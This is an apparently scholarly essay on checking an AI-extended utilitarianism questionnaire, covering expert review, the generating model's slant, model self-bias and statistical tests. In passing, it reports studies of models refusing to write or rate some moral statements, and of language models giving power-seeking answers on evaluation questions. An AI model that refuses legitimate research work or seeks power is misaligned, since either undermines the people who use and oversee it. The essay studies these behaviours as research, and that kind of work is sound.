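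A researcher could recruit two panels from opposing schools of thought and compare their scores. Merino-Soto argues in *Coeficientes V de Aiken* that such comparisons need a formal test, because two small groups will often produce different values of V by chance.

Philosophers also notice distinctions that most respondents don't. The four OUS items on harm call the harmful act "morally right", "permissible" or "morally necessary", or state that it "should be used". To a philosopher, a person may do a permissible act but must do a necessary one. A philosopher might therefore approve two new statements about torture that differ only in this word, judging that they test different strengths of belief. Many respondents would probably take both to mean that torture is acceptable, so the scale would count the same answer twice.

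Repetition is hard to see when experts score statements one at a time. A list of 110 statements contains 5,995 pairs, and fluent wording makes each statement seem fresh. Boone and colleagues had an item about whether the doctor was honest about the child's condition. Its I-CVIs of 0.97 and 0.94 were excellent, but they did not reflect its overlap with another item. A majority of the human experts still wanted to remove it, rightly, because the other item asked whether the doctor was transparent about the same thing.

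Gaps in coverage are even harder to detect, because leaving out a topic doesn't lower the average of the item scores. Forty statements about assassinating dictators could all be relevant, clear and different from one another, and each could earn full marks, even though the set would omit experiments, collateral damage, political oppression and every other kind of instrumental harm.

### Comparing experts with language models

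Boone and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 rate their items while playing roles such as surgeon, emergency physician and parent. The models finished the first round within two hours, while the human panel took two weeks. Across both rounds, the human and model panels reached the same verdict on 89 to 100 percent of the items in each questionnaire.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks. The published indices imply that in the first round, at least two of the three people approved each of the 40 items, so a program that approved everything would have matched the majority every time. The study shows that models can agree with people about acceptable items, but it had too few bad items to test whether either can detect them.

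The models' average ratings were also somewhat higher in six of eight comparisons, although only one difference was statistically significant. In the second round, when a single model played all the roles, the panel's ratings agreed perfectly on three of the four sets of items. Such a panel may provide little more information than one expert, however many roles the model plays.

*Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco, 2025) used a task with right and wrong answers. Ten graduate psychology students rated how essential each item from two established questionnaires was to each of the Big Five traits, and the researchers assigned each item to the trait with the most support. Several embedding models sorted the same items by similarity of meaning.

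| Judge | Items describing behaviour | Items using short trait words |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 84% | 72% |
| SurveyBot3000 | 64% | 75% |
| Best embedding model for that questionnaire | 80% | 97.5% |

The comparison gives the models an advantage because the software placed each item by comparing it with other items that the researchers had already grouped under the correct traits. The students had no such groups. Moral statements, with their conditions and exceptions, are also probably more like the descriptions of behaviour, which the students placed slightly better than the best model did.

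The students also put only half of the behavioural items on extraversion under the right trait, although these items came from an established questionnaire. A panel can therefore reject good statements as well as approve bad ones, and a researcher who surveys only the approved statements will never find out that some of the rejected ones were good.

*Leveraging AI for Automatic Item Generation for Psychological Scales* compared eight models from four providers under three kinds of prompt, and experts reviewed the items. The prompt affected quality more than anything else. Many items were clear and fitted the theory, while others were too general or measured something unintended. For a new construct, some items captured aspects that the researcher hadn't thought of. An expert who only compared items with the researcher's definition might have rejected these, so reviewers need a way to mark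 a statement as outside the definition but worth keeping.

None of these studies shows how many bad statements a panel lets through, and an acceptance rate can't show it either. If 90 of GPT-4's 110 statements were good and the panel identified them perfectly, it would keep 90. If only 77 were good, and the panel passed 95 percent of the good ones and half of the bad ones, it would also keep about 90, but 16 or 17 of those would be bad. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to include some statements known to be bad.

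### Giving philosophers more to do than score

*MoReBench* (2025), a test of how well language models reason about moral dilemmas, used experts much more extensively. Its 53 experts had a doctorate or professional experience related to moral philosophy. They wrote 23,018 criteria for judging a model's reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas and gave each criterion a weight from −3 to 3. For example, a criterion could be whether the reasoning identifies a particular person's interests.

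The team drew some of the dilemmas from ethics research, debate competitions and collections of applied ethics cases, using prompts to turn the cases into dilemmas for a model to face. Others came from existing datasets of everyday problems and AI risks.

The instructions required at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, which together had to cover every important consideration without overlapping. A second expert could then edit them or add more. This makes better use of a philosopher than asking her for a single score, because she has to think about what belongs in the set before deciding whether it is complete.

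The team also tested the criteria by having six experts write poor, middling and good reasoning for 30 of the dilemmas. The scores separated the three levels. Five other experts then wrote good arguments for the opposite conclusions. These arguments averaged 0.55, compared with 0.53 for the original good ones, so the criteria did not noticeably favour one side.

Two experts independently judged whether models' responses met the criteria, and they agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75. This shows that experts can apply the criteria consistently. It is weaker evidence that the criteria are the right ones, since two philosophers can agree that a response mentions a promise but disagree about whether the promise matters.

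A team extending the OUS could ask each philosopher, before they see any generated statements, to write five good statements for each subscale and a few that look right but have a specific flaw. Simply inviting philosophers to add statements may not be enough, since none of the eleven on the OUS panel proposed any. The team could then use the good statements to find what the model had missed and the flawed ones to test whether the other panelists notice the flaws.

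Experts can also help before the model writes anything. *Using Artificial Intelligence in Test Construction* (Suárez-Álvarez, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a project to generate reading passages for American school tests. About three-quarters of the existing passages for fourth and eighth graders had similar readability scores, which made them poor examples of either level. The researchers worked with the test developers to choose six typical passages for each grade. Philosophers could similarly choose seed items that differ in the kind of harm or sacrifice involved.

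### A rating form that others can check

On the form below, the experts make separate judgments without seeing which subscale each statement is meant to belong to. They should see the statements in random order, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

| Question about each statement | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which subscale does it belong to? | Harm, beneficence, both or neither |
| How would a committed utilitarian rate it? | 1 to 7 |
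| How would a firm opponent of utilitarianism rate it? | 1 to 7, naming the opponent's theory |
| Could someone agree or disagree for an unrelated reason? | Yes or no, with the reason |
| Would a person without philosophical training understand it? | 1 to 5 |
| How far do you agree with it yourself? | 1 to 7 |

The difference between the two predicted ratings measures discrimination, much as the difference in probabilities would in an automated filter. The last question, which the OUS philosophers also answered, shows whether utilitarians and their opponents on the panel answer differently. This is better evidence than their predictions.

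In a second session, the experts should see all the surviving statements together, sorted by topic. They mark any that repeat one another, list the kinds of harm or sacrifice that are missing, and write a statement for each gap. The new statements are then screened using the first form.

To make the verdict checkable, the team should publish more than the prompts, scores and rejected statements:

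- each expert's field, preferred moral theory and connection to the research team
- each expert's answers to each question, including those about earlier wordings
- V and its interval for the question about clarity, and the level of agreement for each question
- both versions of the scale-level index, if the team reports one at all
- the flawed statements added as a test, and how many of them the panel caught

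A dozen statements with the same kind of flaw would be enough to estimate roughly how often the panel catches it. If the panel caught ten of the twelve, its true detection rate for that kind of flaw would probably lie between 55 and 95 percent.

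## Whether the generating model's own views get into the statements

Marraffini and colleagues had GPT-4 write statements in favour of instrumental harm, even though it mostly disagreed with such statements in the original OUS, averaging only 2.04 on the harm items. A person can write a fair statement of a view she finds repellent, but she may choose different examples from someone who holds it.

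If a model does the same, its statements partly measure its own approach to the subject. This is one form of leakage, which is any effect of the model's opinions or habits of wording on what its statements measure. Leakage is much easier to detect than to explain, because habits of wording can cause it even when the model has no opinion.

### Five routes

The statements in this table are invented. The two in each row belong to the same debate, but most people would probably find one easier to accept.

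| Route | Easier to accept (invented) | Harder to accept (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of case | It is right to shoot down a hijacked plane to save the people in a stadium. | It is right to kill a hospital patient if his organs will save several others. |
| Size of the harm or benefit | It is right to break an innocent person's finger if this saves ten lives. | It is right to torture an innocent person for a week if this saves ten lives. |
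| Hedging | In rare and tragic cases, it may be right to harm an innocent person to save several others. | It is right to harm an innocent person to save several others. |
| Caricature of a rejected view | Some acts are wrong even if they would save more lives. | Keeping one's own hands clean matters more than thousands of deaths. |
| Refusal | It is right to lie to one patient if this helps doctors cure many others. | It is right to infect prisoners with a deadly virus if this leads to a vaccine. |

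In the last row, a model might write the statement about the lie and decline to write the one about the prisoners. The finished scale would then contain only mild harms, and respondents would look more tolerant of harm than they are.

The generating model's opinion isn't enough to predict whether scores will rise or fall. A model trained to avoid harm might use torture as the standard example, which lowers agreement, or add "in rare and tragic cases", which raises it. Both can happen in the same set and cancel out, so that the average looks normal even though many of the statements are skewed.

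The few published harm statements from the extended set should make harm easier to accept, because they describe larger benefits than the OUS items do. The OUS items are mostly about saving several people or hundreds, while the new ones are about relief for millions, the safety of countless innocents or the prevention of a nuclear war. But a handful of statements is a poor sample, and high stakes are common in writing about moral dilemmas whatever the writer's opinion.

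Refusals are the hardest route to detect, because a statement the model never wrote leaves no trace in the finished set. Marraffini and colleagues don't mention any. Most of the evidence concerns models that refuse to answer questions. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), on how safety training affects models' cultural knowledge, lists gender roles, LGBTQ+ issues and religiously charged moral positions as topics on which models frequently refuse or deflect. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), two Llama 3.1 models refused to rate moral rules more often than the other models did. Rating a statement is a different task from writing one, but if refusals to write vary in the same way, the gaps in a scale will depend on which model wrote it.

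### The statements Derek Parfit was supposed to reject

A vague instruction can produce statements close to caricature. Perez and colleagues asked their generator for statements that a person who "shares beliefs with Derek Parfit" would reject, and it often produced statements such as "I support slavery". Parfit, a British moral philosopher with some unusual views, argued that it doesn't matter in itself whether the person who wakes up tomorrow is really you. A useful statement would be "What matters in survival is that the future person is me" (an invented example), which he would reject but most people would accept.

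Parfit would certainly reject that, but so would nearly everyone else. Perez and colleagues attributed the result to their own instructions, and thought they should have asked for statements that Parfit would reject but another philosopher would accept. The generator need not be biased against Parfit to produce such a statement. If it has learned little about him, it has few better options than something abhorrent, which almost anyone would reject.

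The same shortcut would spoil the reversed items on a utilitarianism scale. A generator asked for statements that a utilitarian would reject could write "Other people's suffering is none of my concern". Utilitarians, their philosophical opponents and most of the public would all disagree with that statement, so a researcher who scored disagreement as utilitarian would count many non-utilitarians as utilitarians.

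The kind of model that Perez and colleagues used has leanings on ethics. They found that training chatbots on human feedback moved their answers away from moral nihilism and the view that the ends justify the means, and towards several ethical theories, especially virtue ethics. The preference model, which also filtered the statements, had similar leanings. At the largest size they tested, it and the chatbot trained with it leaned the same way on 95.5 percent of the 133 behaviours. A filter like this is unlikely to remove a slant that it shares with the generator.

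Perez and colleagues also found that the statements for one side of a topic were usually better than those for the other, though which side was better varied. It would be easy to check whether the weaker side tends to be the one the generator rejects, which would suggest that its opinions affect the quality of the statements. Otherwise, some positions may just be harder to express in many different ways, as one crowdworker suspected.

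### Human and model authors on the same subject

The best evidence that authorship matters comes from questions about AI risk. Perez and colleagues gave crowdworkers and a model similar instructions for writing questions about 16 tendencies, such as seeking power or wealth. Other crowdworkers rated the human-written questions slightly more relevant, at 4.39 out of 5 compared with 4.13 for the model-written ones. They agreed with the intended answer for 97 percent of the human-written questions and 93 percent of the model-written ones.

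In 2024, another team gave both the human-written and the model-written questions to newer models. How often a model showed each tendency differed between the two sets by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. The rates should have been about equal if both sets measured the same tendencies equally well. The difference was statistically significant for 14 of the 16 tendencies. In the most extreme case, Haiku gave power-seeking answers to 25 percent of the human-written questions and 88 percent of the model-written ones.

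The 88 percent figure may be wrong, because the team found inverted answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking in the model-written sets. If the figure comes from an inverted key, Haiku gave power-seeking answers to only 12 percent of the model-written questions, fewer than to the human-written ones. Correcting this result would lower Haiku's average gap only from 23 points to about 20, so the averages are safer evidence than this one example.

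The team also trained a simple classifier on embeddings of the questions to tell the human-written ones from the model-written ones. It was right 99 percent of the time, although team members found the two hard to tell apart when they read random examples. The team then had a newer model write new questions from the original definitions and examples. The average gap fell to 2 or 3 points, but only after the team identified the human writers' main topics, which included the appeal of power and the American presidency, and steered the model towards them. The classifier's accuracy fell to 70 percent.

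Two sets of questions based on the same definition can give quite different results depending on whether people or a model wrote them, and choice of topic accounts for part of the difference. The model may have written about other topics because they were more common in its training text, so this doesn't show that its opinions were responsible. The human-written questions also had a uniform format, while the model-written ones had varied headings, and a few contained hints about which answer showed the tendency.

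Wording can also change answers when nobody has tried to change the meaning. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers machine-translated a political questionnaire from English into German and back. Models' answers to the original and reworded English items correlated at 0.92. But a 2.1-point gap between GPT-3.5's economic scores in two languages disappeared with the new wording, even though there was no evident reason for machine translation to favour either result.

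To test directly whether the model's views affect the statements, a researcher would have to change those views and keep everything else the same. The researcher could instruct one model to write as a utilitarian in one run and as an opponent of utilitarianism in another, using the same seed items, topics and format, then give both sets of statements to the same respondents. A difference in the responses would show that an assigned view can get into the statements. Fine-tuning two copies of the model towards opposite views would be a stronger test, because a model's usual leanings may affect its writing differently from an assigned role.

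Whether a human or a model wrote a statement may also affect how a model screens it. When the 2024 team used GPT-4o-mini to grade the questions, it gave the model-written ones an average of 8.1 out of 10 and the human-written ones 7.2, whereas crowdworkers had rated the human-written ones higher. The grading instructions differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it is reason enough not to assume that a screening model is neutral between human and model authors.

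### Models that take their own tests

Leakage would be most worrying if a model answered the statements it wrote differently from those written by others. Two studies from 2025 found something similar on tests where some answers are better than others. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding and then take one another's tests.

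Because some tests are harder than others, they divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on a test written by people. Suppose a model scores 66 percent on its own test, where the reference average is 60, and 50 percent on the human-written test, where the reference average is 50. The ratios are 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10. The measured self-bias averaged 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding.

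The team then tested three possible causes separately. To measure the effect of style, they had each model reword human-written questions. To measure the effect of topic, they used the model's own questions but had another model, o3-mini, reword and answer them in place of a person. To measure the effect of wrong answer keys, they kept the human-written questions and let the model supply the answers, because a model that makes the same mistake in the key and on the test is marked correct.

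| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Topic | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong keys made up 67 percent of the combined effect in mathematics and 80 percent in language understanding. The three parts add up to more than the total self-bias, so they must overlap.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied translation, where many answers are acceptable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts, translated all the texts, and ranked the translations. The paper defines a model's self-bias as its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests, so a negative number means the model did better on its own test.

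The averages for translation into English from four less common languages were −0.26 for Gemini, −0.29 for GPT-4.1 and −0.55 for Claude. Each model ranked itself first. When separate software scored the translations, the figures shrank to −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. Much of the original effect, especially Claude's, therefore came from the models' own scoring. There is no equivalent scoring step when survey respondents only state how much they agree.

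The rest seems to come largely from repetitive writing. In two of these languages, Aymara and Bemba, 22 percent of Gemini's texts were so repetitive that the team classed them as degenerate, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. When the texts were in English, self-bias stayed within 0.15 of zero. Xu and colleagues also reduced self-bias by selecting the most varied texts. For GPT-4.1, it was −0.30 on the 50 least varied texts and −0.20 on the 50 most varied.

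These results don't transfer directly to moral statements. Moral statements have no right answers, so they can't have wrong answer keys, the main cause of self-bias in mathematics and language understanding. On a test where the average model scores 60 percent, topic and style together would account for about 2.7 points of self-bias in mathematics and 0.8 in language understanding. The extended set is also in English, and models write more varied text in English.

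A moral scale doesn't measure performance, so any effect of a model having written the statements itself would be on how much it agrees with them. The direction of that effect is uncertain. The model might agree more because it phrases the statements in ways that suit its training, or less because it writes textbook examples of what it was trained to reject.

### Crossing authors with respondents

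If a model rates its own harm statements higher than another model's, it may favour its own writing, or it may have written about milder harms, which every respondent would rate higher. These explanations need different remedies, and a study whose statements all come from one model cannot distinguish between them.

A similar problem arises when models act as judges. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) notes that a judge that rates all models generously will also seem to favour its own family. After allowing for this, the study found no favouritism large enough to inflate its results. Xu and colleagues' figures contain a possible example. When the models answered English prompts from a chatbot comparison task, GPT-4.1's self-bias was −0.21, but it also gave Gemini and Claude better ranks than the other judges did, by 0.12 and 0.11, so perhaps half of its apparent self-preference was general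 generosity.

The solution is to have several models write statements and several models, including those that wrote them, answer all of the statements. The smallest version uses two models. The following averages for instrumental harm are invented.

| Respondent | Statements by X | Statements by Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Model Y | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Model Y's statements are easier to accept in general, averaging 3.45 across the two respondents against 2.85 for Model X's. This 0.6-point difference lowers X's apparent preference for its own statements and raises Y's. X rates its own statements 0.2 points lower than Y's, which looks like the opposite of self-favouring, while Y rates its own a full point higher than X's.

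Averaging the two own-minus-other differences cancels it:

(−0.2 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.4.

Each model therefore rates its own statements about 0.4 points higher than their general difficulty would predict. This is a statistical interaction, because the effect depends on the combination of author and respondent. It affects comparisons between models: the two respondents look almost equally opposed to harm on X's statements, with a gap of 0.1, but the gap is 0.9 on Y's.

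The number of statements a researcher needs depends on the size of the effect they want to detect. If the difference between the two models' ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5 across statements, and each model writes 40, the standard error of the own-statement effect is 0.5 × 1.5 × √(2/40), or about 0.17. The researcher could then detect an effect of 0.4 but not one of 0.2, which would take about 160 statements from each model to detect with similar confidence.

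A better study would have four or five models write the statements, including two from the same company to test whether models also favour statements written by another model from their own company. It should also include a set written by people, on which no responding model could have an author's advantage. If every model-written set differs from the human-written set in the same direction, the models share some habit, which the interaction between author and respondent would not reveal on its own.

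### GPT-4 did not answer its own statements

GPT-4 wrote the new statements but was not among the nine models that answered the extended set, so Marraffini and colleagues avoided the most direct form of self-testing, in which a model answers statements it wrote. On average, the nine models rated the new harm statements 0.14 points higher than the original ones and the new beneficence statements 0.08 points lower. Using GPT-4 to write the statements doesn't seem to have changed these models' answers much, although the averages could hide shifts in opposite directions.

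Another OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, converted the replies to numbers. It had little room to introduce a slant because most replies ended with an explicit rating, but checking the unclear replies by hand would have shown whether it did.

Leaving out the model that wrote the statements doesn't remove habits that models share. Models learn from much of the same text, and developers train most of them to be cautious about harm. Some developers also train smaller models on replies from larger ones, which can pass on more specific habits. *AdAEM* presents an automated method for finding differences in models' values, because generic questions often capture only the safety values that models share. Shared habits could likewise lead all nine models to give the same low rating to a harm statement written like a standard safety warning.

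One could easily check how closely the nine models resemble GPT-4 as respondents. Kundu and colleagues calculated agreement between pairs of models on these statements with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so two respondents answering at random score about 0.5. If GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.9, replacing one with the other as respondent would provide little protection against shared habits.

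In later work, the separation is weaker. Erisken and colleagues' respondents included models closely related to GPT-4, which wrote the original statements, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the reversed ones. Reversing the statements therefore also changed which model wrote them. The shifts in the answers are probably too large to be explained by the change of model, but a researcher who wants to measure the effect of reversal precisely should have the same model write both versions.

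### How far the remedies go

Many researchers still rely on a single model. For *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models* (2025), four agents running on GPT-4o wrote a questionnaire on social attitudes, checked its questions against the theory, looked for ambiguous ones and rewrote those that failed. Because all four agents use the same model, a slant that GPT-4o doesn't recognise can pass through every stage.

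**Using several generators** reduces the effect of each one. If three models write equal shares of a scale, each can have an advantage as author on only a third of the statements. Yuan and colleagues found roughly the improvement this predicts. Simply pooling tests from three models reduced self-bias to 0.031, and pooling tests from seven reduced it to 0.008. Their full method also shared topics between models, had the models reword one another's questions, and corrected the answer keys. It reduced self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 on average.

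However, pooling statements from several models can't remove views that all the models share. Rewording is also riskier for moral statements than for mathematics problems, since a second model might drop the word "innocent" from a statement about harm and change its meaning while the sentence still reads well. The researcher should record who wrote each statement so that others can check later whether authorship affected the answers.

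Writing statements in both directions helps only if any bias from the generator affects both sides equally. Suppose a respondent's true score is 3. Without leakage, she would rate utilitarian statements 3 and opposing ones 5, which becomes 3 when the researcher reverses the scale. If the generator makes every statement half a point more attractive, her ratings become 3.5 and 5.5. The second reverses to 2.5, so the average is still 3.

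But if the generator instead presents utilitarianism attractively and caricatures its opponents, she gives the utilitarian statements 3.5 and the opposing ones only 4.5, which also becomes 3.5 when reverse-scored. Her average rises to 3.5, as it would have without any reversed statements. A scale written in both directions can therefore look balanced and keep all of this bias. A better safeguard is to have committed supporters of each view check the statements written on its behalf.

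**Human-written controls** reveal habits that all the models share, if the controls match the generated statements in topic and format. Without matching, a researcher could repeat the problem in the AI-risk comparison, where topic and layout differed along with the author. The discarded OUS candidates could also serve as controls. People have their own views and habits, though, as the many trolley cases in the first OUS pool show.

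**Keeping experts unaware of who wrote each statement** stops them from being harsher or more lenient towards a machine. This should be easy if model-written and human-written statements are as hard to tell apart as the AI-risk questions were. But experts can't correct differences they don't see, and a classifier could separate those questions almost perfectly by differences that readers barely noticed. Experts are more useful for spotting an unfair hedge or a caricature in a single statement than for noticing a slant across ninety statements.

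It is best for the researcher, rather than the generating model, to choose the case and the size of the harm. Fränken and colleagues did something similar when they fixed the structure of their dilemmas in advance and had GPT-4 fill in the details. For instrumental harm, a researcher could list six kinds of harm, such as deception, imprisonment and death, and combine each with three sizes of benefit. Every generator would then write one statement in each direction for each of the 18 combinations, or 36 in all. If a model refuses to write one, the researcher can easily see which statement is missing and have a person write it.

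## Whether the new statements measure what the old ones did

Even if the new statements are free of any slant from GPT-4, they could measure something other than what the OUS measures. The main evidence that they measure the same thing comes from the nine models that answered both the original nine statements and the 90 new ones. Marraffini and colleagues found that each model's averages on the two sets were close, and concluded that the models' moral positions extend beyond the wording of the OUS.

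### The comparison of old and new averages

An ordinary significance test can't show that two averages are the same. It starts by assuming that they are equal, and failing to reject that assumption may only mean that there were too few answers. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the true difference is at least as large as some margin Δ, then asks whether the data rule this out. For an observed difference *d* with standard error SE, the test statistic is

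*t* = (Δ − |*d*|) / SE.

In a large sample, a value above about 1.65 rules out a difference of Δ or more at the 5 percent level. Marraffini and colleagues set Δ at one point on the seven-point scale. The table gives seven of their 18 comparisons.

| Model and subscale | Old average | New average | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, harm | 2.02 | 1.73 | −0.29 | <0.001 |
| Mistral 7B, harm | 3.22 | 3.36 | 0.14 | <0.001 |
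| Yi 6B, harm | 3.72 | 4.13 | 0.41 | <0.001 |
| Falcon 7B, harm | 3.89 | 4.69 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, beneficence | 6.14 | 5.98 | −0.16 | <0.001 |
| Llama 3 70B, beneficence | 4.01 | 4.48 | 0.47 | <0.001 |
| Mistral 7B, beneficence | 5.58 | 4.95 | −0.63 | <0.001 |

In 15 of the 18 comparisons, the old and new averages differ by less than half a point. The models also rank similarly on the two sets. The correlation between old and new scores across the nine models, calculated from the published averages, is 0.96 for instrumental harm and 0.85 for impartial beneficence.

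Each new subscale also correlates more strongly with its old counterpart than with the other old subscale. The new harm averages correlate at 0.63 with the old beneficence averages, and the new beneficence averages at 0.47 with the old harm averages. This is the best evidence for the extended set, because statements unrelated to the originals would be unlikely to reproduce the original ranking of the models so well.

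Nine models is a small sample, though, and eight of them come from just four developers (two each of Falcon, Llama 3, Mistral and Yi). Even if all nine were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 0.82 to 0.99 for harm and from 0.44 to 0.97 for beneficence.

Five of the 18 comparisons also use averages that the paper elsewhere discards because the model's answers to the OUS were too erratic. Leaving these out changes the correlations little, to 0.97 for harm (five models) and 0.87 for beneficence (eight models).

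### A margin of one point

The equivalence test is much less convincing than the correlations. Lay people's scores have a standard deviation of about 1.2 on each subscale, so a one-point difference is more than 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a large effect.

Elsewhere, the paper reports much smaller gaps as significant. Mixtral 8x7B's beneficence average is 4.21 against lay people's 3.65, and GPT-3.5's harm average is 3.03 against their 3.31. Nine of the 22 significant gaps between models and lay people on the OUS are smaller than one point. The new statements could therefore move a model's score by more than some of these gaps and still count as equivalent to the old ones.

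With a margin of half a point, only 11 of the 18 comparisons would pass, even if every answer counted as independent.

Falcon 7B's harm score fails the test even with the wider margin, although the paper's text reports success for every model. Its average moved from just below neutral to clearly above it. Falcon 7B is a weak counterexample, however, because its harm ratings varied so much that they hardly showed a position. Their standard deviation was about 2.7, close to the scale's maximum of 3, which would mean answering 1 half the time and 7 the other half.

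### Four statements asked sixty times

The published *p*-values also depend on how many answers the test counts as independent. Each model gave 240 answers to the four old harm statements and 2,400 to the 40 new ones. If all of these are independent, Falcon 7B's standard error is

√(2.72²/240 + 2.68²/2,400) = 0.184,

which gives *t* = 0.20 / 0.184 = 1.09 and reproduces the published *p* of 0.14.

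But a statement's peculiarities affect all sixty answers to it. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) calls treating such answers as independent pseudoreplication, and lists it as a common failure in this kind of research.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of answers per statement and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same statement. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers they are worth. Marraffini and colleagues don't report *ρ*, so the table tries several values.

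| Assumed *ρ* | Design effect | Worth of 240 old answers | Worth of 2,400 new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 240 | 2,400 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 35 | 348 |
| 0.3 | 18.7 | 13 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 8 | 79 |
| 1 | 60 | 4 | 40 |

If *ρ* is 0.3, every standard error grows by a factor of √18.7, or 4.3. None of the nine harm comparisons would then pass the equivalence test with a one-point margin, and at most four of the nine beneficence comparisons would.

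The team extended the scale to generalise beyond a few statements, and for that purpose the sample size is the number of statements. Sixty answers to each are plenty for learning how a model rates these exact statements, but they don't make that sample larger.

Writing more statements can't solve the problem, because the OUS has only four statements on harm. Suppose a model's true ratings of different harm statements have a standard deviation of one point. The average of four statements then has a standard error of 0.5, even if the researcher measures each rating perfectly. Even with unlimited new statements and no observed difference, the test couldn't rule out a true difference of less than about 0.8 points (1.65 × 0.5).

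This means the argument for the extended set has to rely on the correlations across models, with very little added by the tiny *p*-values, though it doesn't show that the two sets differ.

### Whether the new statements belong together

A subscale's average can look right even if its statements don't measure a single attitude. Suppose half of the new harm statements involve violence and half involve deception. One model rates the violent ones 1 and the deceptive ones 4, while another rates them all 2.5. Both models average 2.5, but that number describes only the second model's position.

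Kahane and colleagues used the answers of 960 people to find out which candidate OUS statements belonged together. Nine models are far too few for this, because with nine respondents, eight factors can always reproduce every correlation between statements exactly, whatever the statements are about.

In the published averages for the nine models, the harm and beneficence subscales correlate at 0.54 on the old statements and 0.60 on the new ones. The two subscales were almost unrelated among members of the public in the original OUS research, so they may be less separate in language models than in people.

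Again, the sample is too small to be sure. Without Falcon 7B, the correlations fall to 0.42 and 0.30. If the correlations are real, some models may be more utilitarian than others in general, as some moral philosophers are, or some models may simply agree with more statements.

### Agreeing whatever a statement says

Some respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of content, which psychologists call acquiescence. Agreeing with any OUS statement counts as utilitarian, so a respondent who answers 6 to everything scores 6 on both subscales and looks like a committed utilitarian.

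A tendency like this also makes the subscales correlate. Suppose models' attitudes to harm and to beneficence are unrelated and vary equally, but each model adds its own constant to every rating. The correlation between the subscales then equals the share of the variation in each subscale's scores that comes from this constant. A correlation of 0.54 would mean that more than half of that variation had nothing to do with utilitarianism.

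The whole extended set seems to have the same weakness, not only the few statements that later studies print. Erisken and colleagues average the raw ratings of all 90 statements without reversing any. For their reversed versions, they flip the answer scale for every statement so that a high number still means a utilitarian answer. This scoring would be wrong if agreeing with some of the original statements were already the non-utilitarian answer.

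Acquiescence doesn't seem to cause much trouble when people answer the OUS. Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues (2025), in *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*, gave 378 German-speaking adults both the scale and some trolley-style dilemmas. A high number on the dilemmas meant that the sacrifice was wrong. People who always chose high numbers would have pushed the correlation between the dilemma ratings and the harm subscale upwards, but it was −0.64. The scale's two subscales correlated at only 0.04, which also makes a strong general tendency to agree unlikely.

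Reversed statements can separate a model's position from its tendency to agree. If the model's position on the seven-point scale is *p* and its tendency to agree adds *a* to each rating, it rates a utilitarian statement *p* + *a* and a true opposite 8 − *p* + *a*. Reverse-scoring turns the second rating into *p* − *a*, so the average of the two scores is *p* and half the difference between them is *a*.

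Suppose a model rates a harm statement 2 and its opposite 3, disagreeing with both. Reverse-scoring the second rating gives 5, so the model's position is 3.5 and its tendency is −1.5. Its rating of the original statement alone would have suggested firm opposition to instrumental harm, although its position is close to neutral.

The large shifts that Erisken and colleagues found for harm follow this pattern. Most models scored low on the original harm statements and much higher on the reversed ones, as they would if they tended to disagree with any statement about harm. Erisken and colleagues suggest that models react to whichever harm comes first, which would produce the same scores. On the reversed harm statements, five of the six models' ratings varied by more than the limit Marraffini and colleagues had set for a consistent position. Only one model exceeded it on the original statements.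 Some of the reversed statements were not true opposites, so faulty wording may explain part of the shift.

Researchers used both directions before the benchmark existed. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) tested Delphi, a model that judges whether described actions are right or wrong, by turning each OUS statement into two scenarios, such as sacrificing one's leg to save another person's life and choosing not to. A model that approved of both would have been easy to detect.

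### How well the original scale holds up

The extended set can measure utilitarianism no better than the OUS it imitates, and the OUS has had mixed results since 2017. Oshiro and colleagues fitted its two-factor model to answers in 15 languages. Only the Greek, Romanian, Russian and Slovak versions reached the comparative fit index (CFI) of at least 0.95 that Kahane and colleagues had required. The English version, with 6,325 respondents, had a CFI of 0.92, and the Hungarian version had a CFI of 0.77.

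Oshiro and colleagues also tested measurement invariance, which is whether a scale works in the same way in different groups. They compared each translation with the English version at several levels:

- **Configural:** the same items belong to the same factors. Six of the 14 translations passed.
- **Metric:** each item also has the same loading. Five passed.
- **Scalar:** people with the same attitude also give each item the same average rating. None passed.

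Without scalar invariance, a difference between two groups' averages may come from the items rather than from people's attitudes. The estimated distortions were small or medium for most items, but in Chinese and Russian they were large for the items about giving a kidney and giving away money. In Chinese, the distortions added up to about five points on the five-item beneficence total, or one point per item. That is as large as the benchmark's equivalence margin.

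More recent studies are more encouraging. One, also titled *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* (2025), tested a Spanish adaptation on 3,427 people in Spain, Chile and Colombia. It supports the two dimensions and reports measurement invariance across the three countries, which share a language.

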